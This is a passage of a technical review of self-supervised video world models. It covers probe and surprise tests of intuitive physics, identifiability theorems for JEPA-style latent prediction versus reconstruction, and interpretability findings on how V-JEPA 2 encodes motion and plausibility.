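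The controls show that the probes needed more than a still image. With an attentive probe on the minimal pairs, repeating a single frame cut V-JEPA's score from 95% to 11% and VideoMAE's from 92% to 16%. Shuffling the frames lowered the scores less, to 72% for V-JEPA and 70% for VideoMAE. On IntPhys 2, shuffling didn't change V-JEPA 2.1's score, so some scenes must contain cues that don't depend on the order of events.

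With random labels, every attentive probe scored between 8% and 20%. Punzo and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe's capacity doesn't explain its success. This is a weak check, because no probe, however powerful, could learn the right answers from random labels. Given true labels, a powerful probe could still compute most of the answer itself.

### Why surprise and probes disagree

The minimal pairs come from InfLevel, GRASP and IntPhys, the benchmarks Garrido and colleagues used. VideoMAEv2 barely beat an untrained network on them when judged by its prediction error, but an attentive probe trained on its latents got nine out of ten pairs right.

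Both results can be correct because a test of surprise depends on the model's predictor as well as its encoder. When the ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out, the encoder only has to record where the ball is while it is visible. An attentive probe can then learn from thousands of labelled examples that such a clip is impossible. The test of surprise also requires the predictor to forecast the ball's return. VideoMAEv2's latents may contain enough information for the probe even if its forecasts leave the ball out.

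The test result also depends on whether the error is measured in pixels or in latents. In pixels, a small missing ball adds little to an error that already includes every badly predicted leaf of the hedge. If the encoder has dropped the leaves, the missing ball makes up more of the error between latents. A model that predicts latents could then do better on the test without predicting the ball any better.

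Trained probes also have a weakness, because the scenes in these benchmarks are so alike that a probe can learn how impossible events look in a particular benchmark. Garrido and colleagues doubted that separate validation scenes would help them choose settings, because information would leak from one set to the other. Punzo and colleagues kept each pair and each recorded event within a single split, but the test pairs still follow the same templates as the training pairs. Garrido and colleagues found that even untrained networks could score well on parts of GRASP by picking up irrelevant cues. Running the attentive probe on an untrained encoder would show how much of the 95% comes from such cues.

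### LeWorldModel's probe results

LeWorldModel, the JEPA that lost the ball in Pong, keeps positions well in its developers' own tests. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, designed it to learn directly from pixels on a single graphics processor in a few hours. Its encoder has about 5 million parameters and turns each frame into 192 numbers. Its predictor has about 10 million parameters. The loss has two terms:

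loss = ‖ẑ′ − z′‖² + λ · SIGReg

Here z′ is the latent of the next frame, ẑ′ is the prediction, and λ is usually 0.1.

Maes and colleagues compared LeWM with PLDM and DINO-WM. The table gives the correlation between a probe's estimate and the true value.

| Quantity | DINO-WM, linear | PLDM, linear | LeWM, linear | DINO-WM, MLP | PLDM, MLP | LeWM, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room: agent's position | 0.824 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
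| Push-T: agent's position | 0.977 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Push-T: block's position | 0.997 | 0.938 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Push-T: block's angle | 0.979 | 0.745 | 0.902 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.990 |
| Cube: cube's position | 0.991 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Cube: cube's horizontal rotation | 0.176 | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.106 | 0.164 |
| Cube: velocity of the arm's joints | 0.763 | 0.115 | 0.095 | 0.852 | 0.536 | 0.386 |

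None of these models learns by reconstructing pixels, so the table compares different ways of predicting latents. LeWM matched or beat PLDM on positions and angles. DINO-WM did better on the block's angle and far better on joint velocity, but its frozen encoder, DINOv2, had learned from about 124 million images and outputs about 200 times as many vectors per frame. The velocity result is odd because the encoder receives single frames. The probe may be predicting velocity from pose, since the scripted controller that generated the data probably tends to move the arm in similar ways from similar poses.

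Other researchers got very different numbers for the same methods. In the Delta-JEPA experiments, LeWM scored only 0.765 for the cube's position with a linear probe, and PLDM scored 0.90 for the cube's rotation with a nonlinear probe. One reason may be that Maes and colleagues tuned PLDM's loss weights on Push-T and ended up with a weight of zero for its inverse-dynamics term. When two versions of one method differ this much, small gaps between methods are hard to interpret.

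Probe accuracy didn't predict which model would plan best. A linear probe located the agent in Two-Room much more accurately from LeWM's latents than from DINO-WM's, yet DINO-WM was better at steering the agent to its target.

Maes and colleagues also measured LeWM's surprise when an object teleported or suddenly changed colour. Teleporting raised it significantly in all three environments, and changing colour didn't. They interpret this as LeWM being more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones. It could also mean that LeWM's latents barely encode colour, since an error measured between latents can't reflect a change in something they omit.

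### Comparing readouts with forecasts

*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a model uses the information a probe can read from it. The paper introduces PokeWorld, a simulation in which a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. These properties can be inferred only from how an object moves or pushes back.

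For each property, Tan and colleagues first trained a separate network to estimate it from the raw observations, which shows roughly how much a model could have learned. They then fitted a linear probe to the frozen latents of a JEPA that uses SIGReg. Finally, they measured how strongly the JEPA's forecasts depend on the property:

S = (change in the forecast per unit of the property) / (change in the true outcome per unit of the property)

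S is 1 if the forecasts depend on the property as the physics does, and 0 if they ignore it.

Of these models, only those trained to predict touch allowed a probe to read stiffness. The probe's R² was −0.01 for a model that received touch readings as input but predicted only latents, 0.43 for one that predicted touch without receiving it, and 0.50 for one that did both. A probe on the raw observations scored 0.78. Stiffness strongly affects the peak force on the finger but hardly changes how an object moves, so encoding it helps a model predict touch but does little to improve a forecast of future latents.

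On recordings from a real robot arm, training with only latents as targets removed the force from the latents, much as training had removed the ball from LeWM's latents in Pong. A probe on an untrained network that received force readings recovered the current force with an R² of 0.91, but after this training the R² fell to −0.16. When the model also had to predict the force and the arm's pose, the R² after training was 0.88.

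Predicting further ahead also made the object's position easier to read out linearly. With a SIGReg weight of 0.1, a vision-only model that predicted one step ahead lost nearly all linearly readable information about the position (R² of 0.05). Adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead raised R² to 0.90. LeWM uses the same weight and predicts only the next frame, though its frames are five simulation steps apart.

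Drag was easier to detect in the model's forecasts than in its latent. The probe recovered drag with an R² of only 0.12 in clips dominated by contact, and even when objects glided freely, it was much less accurate than the observations allow. Yet as drag increased, the free glides in the model's forecasts became shorter at almost exactly the right rate (S = 1.04). Someone who relied only on the probe would have concluded that the model had learned little about drag.

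A probe can also recover a property that the model uses incorrectly in its forecasts. Tan and colleagues trained another model with extra targets designed to make each property easy to read. A probe then recovered drag from free glides almost perfectly, but the model wrongly forecast longer glides for objects with more drag. For mass, the extra targets raised the probe's R² from 0.10 to 0.48, but the forecast effect of a push still depended on mass only about a quarter as strongly as it should.

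Part of the problem was that the usual training objective, matching future latents, did not train the network's forecaster to use all the information the latents held. Tan and colleagues took the model with extra targets, froze its latents, and trained new forecasters to predict what a push would do. A forecaster trained to match future latents had a relative error of 0.34. Training it on the object's displacement instead, with the same latents and examples, cut the error to 0.19. Giving the latent-matching forecaster the true mass, drag and stiffness lowered its error only to 0.33.

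### Holding the data fixed

The large video models differ in their training data and often in image resolution, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the objective. A few smaller experiments come closer to isolating it. Tan and colleagues replaced latent prediction with pixel reconstruction in PokeWorld and kept the data and most of the network the same. The table gives the R² of a linear probe. The models with all sensors also predict touch and the finger's own motion, whichever objective they use for images.

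| Inputs and image objective | Mass | Drag | Stiffness | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sensors, latent prediction | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| All sensors, pixel reconstruction | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Vision only, latent prediction | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Vision only, pixel reconstruction | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Latent prediction made velocity easier to read than pixel reconstruction did, both when the model had all sensors and when it had only images. It also made position easier to read when the model had only images. Stiffness was readable only from the models that predicted touch, whichever objective they used for images. For mass and drag, latent prediction did better with all sensors, and pixel reconstruction did very slightly better with only images. Each pixel version was trained only once, and switching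 to pixel reconstruction also removed SIGReg. The comparison measured only what a probe could read, so it doesn't show whether either objective makes a model more likely to use what its latent contains.

Kosova and Croce also matched their encoders but got the opposite result for a simulated walking figure. Its pose and velocity were easier to read from the autoencoder. Maes and colleagues tested the objective by adding a reconstruction loss to LeWM, which lowered its success rate on Push-T from 96% to 86%. The success rate measures planning rather than readout, and it varied by several points between runs.

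Medical images allow a matched comparison at a larger scale, though the facts read out are diagnoses rather than physical quantities. In *Pretext Matters*, Ivezić, Pleasure and colleagues (2026) trained a masked autoencoder, I-JEPA and DINOv3, a later relative of DINO, with the same small encoder. They trained one set of models on 4.7 million ultrasound frames and another on about 5 million patches of microscope slides. They then froze the encoders and trained a linear probe for ultrasound and, for the slides, a small attention-based classifier that combines each slide's patches. The table gives some of the results as AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 50% is chance.

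| Task | Masked autoencoder | I-JEPA | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound: fatty liver disease | 65.9% | 98.7% | 86.7% |
| Ultrasound: malignant gallbladder lesion | 66.2% | 77.8% | 80.0% |
| Ultrasound: malignant breast tumour | 76.6% | 76.8% | 77.9% |
| Slides: type of lung cancer | 77.1% | 54.8% | 91.4% |
| Slides: subtype of ovarian cancer | 73.5% | 55.2% | 92.0% |
| Slides: grade of prostate cancer | 81.9% | 64.0% | 87.0% |

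I-JEPA beat the masked autoencoder on all eight ultrasound tasks, though only barely on breast tumours, but lost on four of the five slide tasks. Ivezić and colleagues attribute this to where the useful information lies in each kind of image. Ultrasound images are noisy, and fatty liver disease shows in the overall appearance of the organ, which helps predict hidden regions from visible ones. On a slide, the diagnosis depends on fine local detail that I-JEPA may smooth away. This fits the linear theory, in which reconstruction does better when the irrelevant variation is weak. But Ivezić and colleagues used each method's published settings, which may suit some kinds of image better than others.

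I-JEPA and DINOv3 both compute their errors in latent space, but on four of the five slide tasks their results differed more from each other than either did from the masked autoencoder's. DINOv3 learns mainly by matching small crops of an image to larger ones, which rewards it for keeping local details that identify the whole image. For these slides, the prediction task mattered more than whether the target was latents or pixels.

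## When a latent space recovers the true variables of the world

A probe result describes one trained network. *Identifiability* is stronger because it guarantees that every encoder that reaches the minimum training loss has recovered the true variables of the world, up to some known ambiguity.

Suppose a scene has only two variables, the ball's horizontal position z₁ and the brightness of the daylight z₂, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The camera turns them into a frame, x = g(z), and the encoder turns the frame into a latent. Let h(z) be the whole path from the true variables to the latent. Three possible latents are

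plain: (z₁, z₂)

mixed: ((z₁ + z₂)/√2, (z₁ − z₂)/√2)

bent: (z₁, z₂ + z₁²)

All three latents contain both variables in full and, with a suitable predictor, allow equally good forecasts of the scene, so forecast accuracy doesn't distinguish them. Only the plain latent is *disentangled*, meaning that each number describes one variable. A linear probe can recover both variables from the mixed latent, but it can't recover the brightness exactly from the bent one. *Linear identifiability* guarantees that h(z) = Az for some invertible matrix A, which rules out bending but allows mixing.

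### Why a plain JEPA loss leaves the coordinates open

Suppose an encoder f and a predictor p reach zero error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, point out that for any invertible matrix A, the pair

encoder: A f(x)

predictor: A p(A⁻¹z)

also has zero error. The new predictor undoes the change of coordinates, makes the old prediction and applies the change again. The loss is the same for every choice of A, so it can't favour the plain latent over a mixed one.

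Zhang and colleagues trained separate JEPAs on different views of the same scenes and found that an approximately linear map connected their latents. A classifier trained on one model's latents could then work on the other's without retraining. They attribute this to the freedom to choose A, but that explanation is incomplete. If the predictor is flexible enough, any invertible function can replace A, including a nonlinear one. The freedom to choose A therefore explains why two models might differ, but not why they would differ only by a linear map.

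### Why bending lowers the correlation between views

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that one kind of JEPA does rule out bending, in a world that meets certain conditions. They begin with three assumptions about the true variables:

- The variables are independent, and each one's next value depends only on its own current value.
- Their distribution doesn't change over time.
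- Each next value is a function of the current value plus independent noise.

For the main theorem they also assume that every variable follows a standard Gaussian and changes according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values. All the variables share the same ρ. The encoder must be able to recover the variables from the image, and its latent has exactly as many numbers, N, as the world has variables.

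The learner is LeJEPA without a predictor. It minimises

E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖²

on the condition that h(z) follows a standard Gaussian, which is what SIGReg pushes towards. Since each number in the latent then has variance 1, its average squared change between views is 2 minus twice its correlation between them. Minimising the loss therefore means finding the features with the highest correlation.

Let ρ be 0.9. A latent number that copies z₁ has a correlation of 0.9. Compare it with the quadratic feature q(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, which also has mean 0 and variance 1. Squaring the equation for z′ and averaging over the noise gives

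average of z′² = ρ²z² + 1 − ρ²

Subtracting 1 and dividing by √2 turns this into

average of q(z′) = ρ² q(z)

The quadratic feature's correlation is thus ρ², or 0.81, and its average squared change is 0.38 instead of 0.20. A purely cubic feature has an even lower correlation, 0.729.

Any feature of Gaussian variables splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, built from functions called Hermite polynomials. The parts don't correlate with one another, even across views. If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are their shares of the feature's variance, the feature's correlation is

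w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

The correlation equals ρ only if the feature is entirely linear. If ρ is 0.9, moving a tenth of the variance into the quadratic part lowers the correlation to 0.891. The N numbers in the latent also have to be uncorrelated, so they must cover all N independent linear features. This proves the theorem that the loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and that an encoder reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Klindt and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, taking some standard results as axioms.

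### The converse, the error bound and planning

By the converse theorem, under the three general assumptions, the variables must be Gaussian if every minimiser of the loss is linear. For other distributions, the feature with the highest correlation still either always rises or always falls as the true variable increases, but along a curve. The latent then keeps the order of values but distorts the distances between them.

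Klindt and colleagues summarise the two theorems as "if and only if", which is slightly too strong because the forward theorem needs the linear transition and the shared ρ as well as Gaussian variables. Suppose the ball's position has a correlation of 0.9 between frames and the daylight, which changes more slowly, has a correlation of 0.95. The quadratic feature of the daylight then has a correlation of 0.95², or 0.9025, which is higher than the ball's. A whitened latent with two numbers therefore does better by storing the daylight and its square than by storing the daylight and the ball's position. Klindt and colleagues saw this substitution in an experiment. It happens when one variable changes more than about twice as fast as another, which makes the bias towards slow features exact.

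No real training run reaches the minimum, so they also bound the error. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds the best value for a linear encoder, and ε the distance of the latent's covariance matrix from that of a whitened latent. Then for some rotation Q

E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

In the two-variable scene, where the total variance is 2, a perfectly whitened latent with ρ = 0.9 and an excess loss of 0.018 gives D = 0.1 and an error of at most 0.11. With ρ = 0.99, the same excess loss allows an error of about 1.7, so the bound guarantees almost nothing, because linear and nonlinear features are hard to tell apart when frames are nearly identical. The bound requires the latent to be close to whitened, not exactly Gaussian, so Das and Chaudhari's finding that trained LeJEPA latents aren't Gaussian doesn't undermine it.

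By the last theorem, if h(z) = Qz and the cost stays the same when the state rotates, the best plan in the latent space is also the best plan in the true variables. Distance to a goal is such a cost, but in the two-variable scene it weights errors in brightness and position equally. Someone who cares only about the ball's position must first find the latent direction that encodes it, for instance with a linear probe. The theorem also assumes a correct model of how actions change the latent, but does not guarantee that training produces one.

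### What happens when the assumptions fail

Under ideal conditions, the predictions hold very closely. Klindt and colleagues scrambled up to 2,048 Gaussian variables with a nonlinear network, and a linear probe recovered them from the learned latents with an R² above 0.999. A contrastive loss fell to about 0.57 with 128 variables because its similarity measure didn't suit so many dimensions. VICReg's penalties did as well as SIGReg. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) notes that identifiability is therefore no reason to prefer SIGReg. The encoder in this test had the same structure as the inverse of the scrambling network, so the result is stronger evidence for the loss than for any realistic encoder.

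Klindt and colleagues ran a harder test on images of Reacher, the simulated arm, whose two joint angles are the true variables. When they drew the angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem, R² reached 0.95. They then took the angles from recordings of a trained controller moving the arm.

| Frames between the two views | Shoulder angle, R² | Wrist angle, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
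| 4 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The recordings violated several assumptions at once. The wrist's angle clustered around two values, the joints moved at different speeds, and angles could wrap around. With views one frame apart, the correlation was above 0.998, where the error bound is weakest. The same arm was identifiable when it moved at random but not when it moved with a purpose, and Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting training data through something close to random exploration. That is hard to do with ordinary video, which mostly shows purposeful movement by people and animals.

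The planning result also held in the same environment. Klindt and colleagues drew a straight line in the latent space from a start to a goal and looked up the nearest real image at each point. The paths were about as direct as straight lines between the true joint angles when the encoder was trained on Gaussian data, but longer when it was trained on recordings.

Recovery also depends on the number of latent dimensions. In a world of eight variables, a latent with fewer than eight dimensions kept some directions intact and lost the rest. With more than eight, the extra dimensions mostly stayed unused, but in a two-variable world with a spiral distortion, the encoder filled them with nonlinear functions of the variables. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* points out that practical latents have far more dimensions than the world has variables to recover, and that it is an open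 question whether a usable guarantee still holds in that case.

LeWorldModel also has a learned predictor. Klindt and colleagues found that adding a predictor hardly changed recovery (0.989 without one and 0.988 with a small neural network), but they have no proof for this case because a flexible predictor could compensate for a bent latent.

### What the remaining rotation means

Under the theorem, the mixed latent from the two-variable scene is as good a solution as the plain one. A linear probe works equally well on both. But increasing the first number of the mixed latent both moves the ball and brightens the daylight, so someone watching only that number could not tell which had changed. In a latent with hundreds of numbers, each number would usually mix all the variables.

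*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) explains why a better regulariser for the latents' distribution can't fix this. Rotating a standard Gaussian leaves it unchanged, so no test of the distribution can detect a rotation. *DSReg* gets the missing information from how the image depends on each latent number. If the ball's position affects only the lower half of the frame and the daylight affects only the sky, each number in a latent that mixes the two affects both regions. Zheng and colleagues prove that the rotation with the fewest such dependencies recovers every variable, up to order and sign, provided that no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities and that separate effects don't cancel out.

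Their method freezes the encoder, fits small linear regressions from the latent to the observations around many sample points, and then searches for the rotation that makes these regressions sparsest. They describe it as working without reconstruction, although the regressions are a kind of local linear decoder that never influences the encoder. On rendered images, the method did about as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. Raw video may be harder, because two balls that can each roll anywhere in the frame affect the same pixels over time, so the condition fails. *SplitJEPA* (2026) adds pairs of observations that share some of their variables, and uses them to separate the shared variables from the ones that vary.

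### Variables in real scenes

The rolling ball breaks the independence assumption, because its next position depends on its speed as well as its current position. So do leaves blown by the same wind and balls that collide. Another theorem, in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026), lets the next state depend on the whole past in a complicated way. It assumes that the prediction errors, rather than the variables themselves, are Gaussian. That seems reasonable for a ball, but not for a pedestrian who will either step off the kerb or stay, because the likely outcomes form two separate clusters.

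Discrete variables fit a Gaussian even less well. A traffic light has three states, and no function of three states follows a bell curve, so SIGReg penalises a latent number that records the light's state. Klindt and colleagues reply that the variables that matter for a task are often sums of many small influences, which tend towards a Gaussian, though they call this an argument rather than evidence. The overall sway of the hedge could be such a sum.

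Angles and directions are bounded and wrap around. In *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to such variables and proved that a Gaussian is not always the right target distribution for the latents. A viewing direction, for example, is a point on a sphere, and an encoder whose latents spread evenly over a sphere recovers it up to rotation. They trained encoders on images from three simulated worlds, using three target distributions for each, and reported the R² of a linear probe.

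| World | Gaussian target | Sphere target | Torus target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot moving on a plane | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Direction from which a camera views an object | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Arm with two joints | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 |

(A torus is the surface of a ring, on which a point needs two angles. The 0.996 is the average of the five successful runs out of ten; the others averaged 0.60.)

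The low scores for the Gaussian target exaggerate its weakness, because its latent has only two numbers, while the probe has to recover a direction as three coordinates and two angles as four. Two numbers can linearly account for at most two thirds of the variance in three such coordinates and half of it in four, which almost exactly matches the probe's scores. In a fairer test with 128-dimensional states, the Gaussian latent had enough numbers but still scored 0.79, against 0.97 for the matched target. However, the designer has to know the shape of the variables in advance to choose the matched target, and a real scene mixes many shapes.

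All these theorems also assume that the observation determines the variables, so they don't cover the ball's speed when the observation is a single frame, or its position while it is behind the hedge.

### When actions separate the variables

An agent's actions can supply the information that a Gaussian world lacks. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, consider a world of d variables in which each next value depends on some of the current values, on the agent's action and on independent noise. Their loss rewards accurate probabilities for the next latent and, to prevent collapse, a high entropy of the latents:

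loss = −E[log p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})] − λH(z_t)

Here z denotes the learned latent, a the action and H the entropy. They prove that at the optimum each latent number is an invertible function of exactly one true variable. This removes the mixing that remains in the theorem of Klindt and colleagues, but each variable's scale may be stretched. The result doesn't require Gaussian variables.

The main condition is that actions change the variables' behaviour in enough different ways. With d variables, each action has a list of 2d numbers, which are the first and second derivatives of the log probability of each variable's next value, taken with respect to that value. There must be 2d + 1 actions for which subtracting one action's list from each of the others gives 2d linearly independent lists. A scene with eight variables needs 17 such actions.

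This condition is demanding. It fails if the agent can't influence even one variable, such as the leaves of the hedge, because that variable's slope and curvature are then the same for every action. With Gaussian noise, the curvature depends only on the amount of noise, so actions must change how unpredictable each variable is as well as where it tends to go. Most commands to a robot arm mainly change where the variables tend to go.

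Liu and colleagues tested a version of their method on simulated systems. They matched each latent number to a true variable and averaged the rank correlations, with 1 being a perfect score. The score rose from 0.86 with five action settings to 0.96 with fifty. It fell when actions changed only the means or only the noise, and dropped to 0.53 when the researchers hid part of the observation. Results were weaker for causal mechanisms, the subject of the question in the paper's title. The method's F1 score for recovering which variables influence which was about 0.70, where F1 accounts for both missed and false links.

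On images from four control tasks, their method matched individual variables better than LeWorldModel and PLDM did. In one task, a nonlinear probe recovered the state from PLDM's latent with an R² of 0.989, but the score for individual variables was only 0.485, so a latent can encode the state accurately without disentangling its variables. Neither baseline uses the loss in the theorem, so the guarantee doesn't apply to an ordinary JEPA just because it takes actions as input.

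### Guarantees for models that reconstruct

Like a plain JEPA loss, pixel reconstruction doesn't determine which coordinates the latent space uses. If an encoder E(x) and a decoder D(z) rebuild every frame, so do the encoder AE(x) and the decoder D(A⁻¹z) for any invertible matrix A. The same holds if any other invertible function replaces A.

Assumptions about the latents' distribution, such as independence, may not be enough to recover them. Nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA) tries to recover independent variables from an unknown nonlinear mixture of them. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that disentangling such variables from the observations alone is impossible in general. For any model with two or more independent variables, infinitely many others produce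 exactly the same distribution of images from thoroughly mixed versions of those variables, so the true set can't be identified from images alone.

With Gaussian variables, a rotation is enough to build such a rival model, but some rivals are nonlinear. One turns every point (z₁, z₂) around the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. The result is a spiral that still follows a standard Gaussian, so a VAE with a flexible enough decoder could learn it and fit single frames just as well. Klindt and colleagues used this spiral as one of their tests, and LeJEPA straightened it out.

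LeJEPA can recover the true variables up to a rotation because it trains on pairs of views, whereas the impossibility theorem concerns single observations. The lack of a decoder is not the reason. Suppose a generative model has an invertible decoder and the transition z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η built in. If it reproduces the distribution of pairs of views exactly, its latents must be standard Gaussian with a correlation of ρ between views. By the Hermite argument, they are then a rotation of the true variables. In this idealised setting, reconstruction therefore has the same guarantee as latent prediction.

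Other generative models use side information instead. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) introduced the identifiable VAE, which also observes an auxiliary variable such as a time index or a class label. If the latents are independent given this variable, and their distribution varies enough with it, the model can recover them up to simple transformations. The auxiliary variable plays the same role as the actions in Liu and colleagues' theorem. Earlier nonlinear ICA methods achieved similar guarantees with self-supervised classification tasks and no decoder.

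The impossibility result also doesn't establish what happens in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that it ignores any structure real data may have, and that a model might naturally settle on the true variables rather than a mixed version. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) shows that when a model has to learn the latents' distribution along with everything else, exact identifiability fails for almost every setting of its parameters, but the ambiguity shrinks towards zero as the number of observed variables grows. An image has many thousands of pixels, so the remaining ambiguity could be negligible. However, the proof doesn't yet extend to general nonlinear decoders, which image models use.

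## Whether the learned representations are modular

The identifiability theorems describe an ideal encoder and give little idea of how a large trained network arranges what it has learned. People often hope that this arrangement is modular, but they use the word in at least three senses, and a network can be modular in one sense but not the others.

*Separation* means different variables lie in different directions of the latent space, so that someone could change the ball's colour without changing its direction of travel. These directions needn't line up with the latent's coordinates, so the variables can be separate even though the theorems determine the latent only up to a rotation. *Reuse* means the network works out a variable once and uses it for every task that needs it. For example, it might use one estimate of the ball's direction both to forecast the ball's position and to recognise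 a sudden reversal as impossible. *Built-in modularity* comes from the designer, who might give the ball one vector and the hedge another.

Ordinary training seems to produce specialised parts more readily than reusable ones. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained small networks on arithmetic, froze them, and searched for the weights that each part of the task needed. When a network had to add and multiply, the two operations shared few weights in the hidden layers. When it had to add two separate pairs of numbers, it learned addition separately for each pair. Deleting the weights that a recurrent network needed for the first pair cut its accuracy on that pair to 2% but left it at 100% on the other. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks struggle to learn to send new data to an existing adder because the same weights have to do the routing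 and the arithmetic. These networks learned from labelled answers, so the result doesn't favour pixel reconstruction or latent prediction, but it is a reason not to expect reusable parts from either.

### A transition a third of the way through

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for separation and reuse inside V-JEPA 2 and compared some of their findings with VideoMAE-v2. They fitted probes at every layer to classify IntPhys clips as possible or impossible. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near chance in the early layers and rose to about 85–95% roughly one third of the way through. It peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The giant VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar transition, but the smaller versions didn't show it reliably.

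Joseph and colleagues rendered clips of a single ball rolling in a straight line, in one of eight directions and at one of seven speeds, to find out which quantities become readable at this depth. Linear probes could read the speed from early layers but the direction only from the transition onwards. Before the transition, information about direction was scattered across patches and tied to their positions. Afterwards, a single patch was often enough to read the direction, and a probe trained on one half of the frame also worked on the other half.

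Detecting shuffled frames became possible at about the same depth. Counting objects, classifying photographs and recognising actions showed no such jump, so the transition seems specific to tasks that depend on the order of events.

Joseph and colleagues also found that acceleration was readable as early as velocity, and they conclude that the network doesn't derive one from the other. Their clips can't really show this. Every accelerating ball started from rest under a constant force, so the distance it covered was enough to determine its acceleration.

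### Direction and plausibility in separate subspaces

If the network reused its estimate of direction to judge plausibility, the two might share part of the latent space. Joseph and colleagues tested this in the Large version of V-JEPA 2, whose vectors have 1,024 numbers. They fitted a linear probe for direction, removed the feature it used from the latent, and repeated this on the remainder until the probes did little better than chance. Direction took roughly 40–50 features at the transition and up to 80 near the output, while plausibility took about 20.

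The weights of all the probes for one variable span a subspace. The principal angles between two subspaces are 0° where they share a direction and 90° where they are perpendicular. From the transition until the last few layers, the average principal angle was 69–75° between the subspaces for direction and plausibility, and 80–83° between those for speed and plausibility. Joseph and colleagues describe the subspaces as nearly orthogonal.

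These are almost exactly the angles that unrelated subspaces would have. A random subspace with 128 of the 1,024 dimensions captures on average an eighth of any vector's squared length, which corresponds to an angle of 69°. One with 24 dimensions captures about 2%, which corresponds to 81°. Direction therefore appears closer to plausibility than speed does only because its subspace is larger. The method may also push the result towards chance, because each probe fitted more than a thousand weights to a few hundred ball clips, which may have left many of the weights poorly determined.

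Changing the direction stored in the latent also took dozens of dimensions. Joseph and colleagues altered the latents of test clips so that a set of probes would read a direction of 90°, then checked the result with a separate probe trained on different clips from the first set. Without this steering, the separate probe's readings were on average 83° from the target. Steering with one to five of the original probes left an error of more than 50°, and steering with 20 reduced it to 12°. Each probe reads a sine and a cosine, so steering with 20 meant controlling about 40 dimensions.

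Much of V-JEPA 2's encoding of the ball's direction is probably redundant, since two numbers would be enough to specify a direction. Many individual units respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and their preferred directions together cover the full circle. The sequence of probes also fits a code made of repeated sine–cosine pairs. Editing the ball's direction would require changing most of these copies together. The experiment measured a probe's reading, not V-JEPA 2's forecast, so it doesn't establish that the forecast would change to match the edit.

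### Suppressing local attention

A video transformer combines information from different patches through units called attention heads. At the transition, some heads in V-JEPA 2 concentrate on patches that are unusually close in space and time. Joseph and colleagues blocked attention to nearby patches in these layers and measured what probes could still decode. One time step in the table covers two frames, and each frame is 14 patches wide.

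| Attention blocked | Direction, R² | Plausibility, accuracy | ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 7 patches away | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Up to 3 time steps away | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Combined, 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Combined, 13 patches and 6 time steps | Below 0 | 50.8% | 11.2% |

Moderate blocking damaged performance on direction and plausibility but hardly affected the classification of photographs. Joseph and colleagues conclude that both abilities depend on the same local processing, even though their results lie in different subspaces. This would be a kind of reuse in which the two abilities share a computation but not a variable.

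The two abilities also failed under different conditions. Blocking three time steps reduced the accuracy of plausibility judgements almost to chance but left direction fairly readable. The milder combined blocking made direction almost unreadable but left plausibility accuracy well above chance. The network's plausibility judgements therefore can't depend entirely on direction being linearly readable.

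### Does V-JEPA 2 contain a physics engine?

Some cognitive scientists think that people have an intuitive *physics engine*, a compact set of variables such as position and velocity that they use for every physical judgement. Joseph and colleagues argue that V-JEPA 2 has nothing similar. Direction is spread over dozens of dimensions, and the plausibility probes don't use it. They conclude that the network builds separate representations for separate tasks.

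The angles alone are weak evidence for this. A layer can use the direction stored in one subspace to compute whether an event is possible and write the result to another, so separate subspaces don't show that the direction was ignored. The attention test is better evidence because it interferes with the computation. But IntPhys is an awkward choice for testing whether direction is reused, since two of its three kinds of violation are objects that vanish or change shape, which can be recognised without knowing which way anything is moving.

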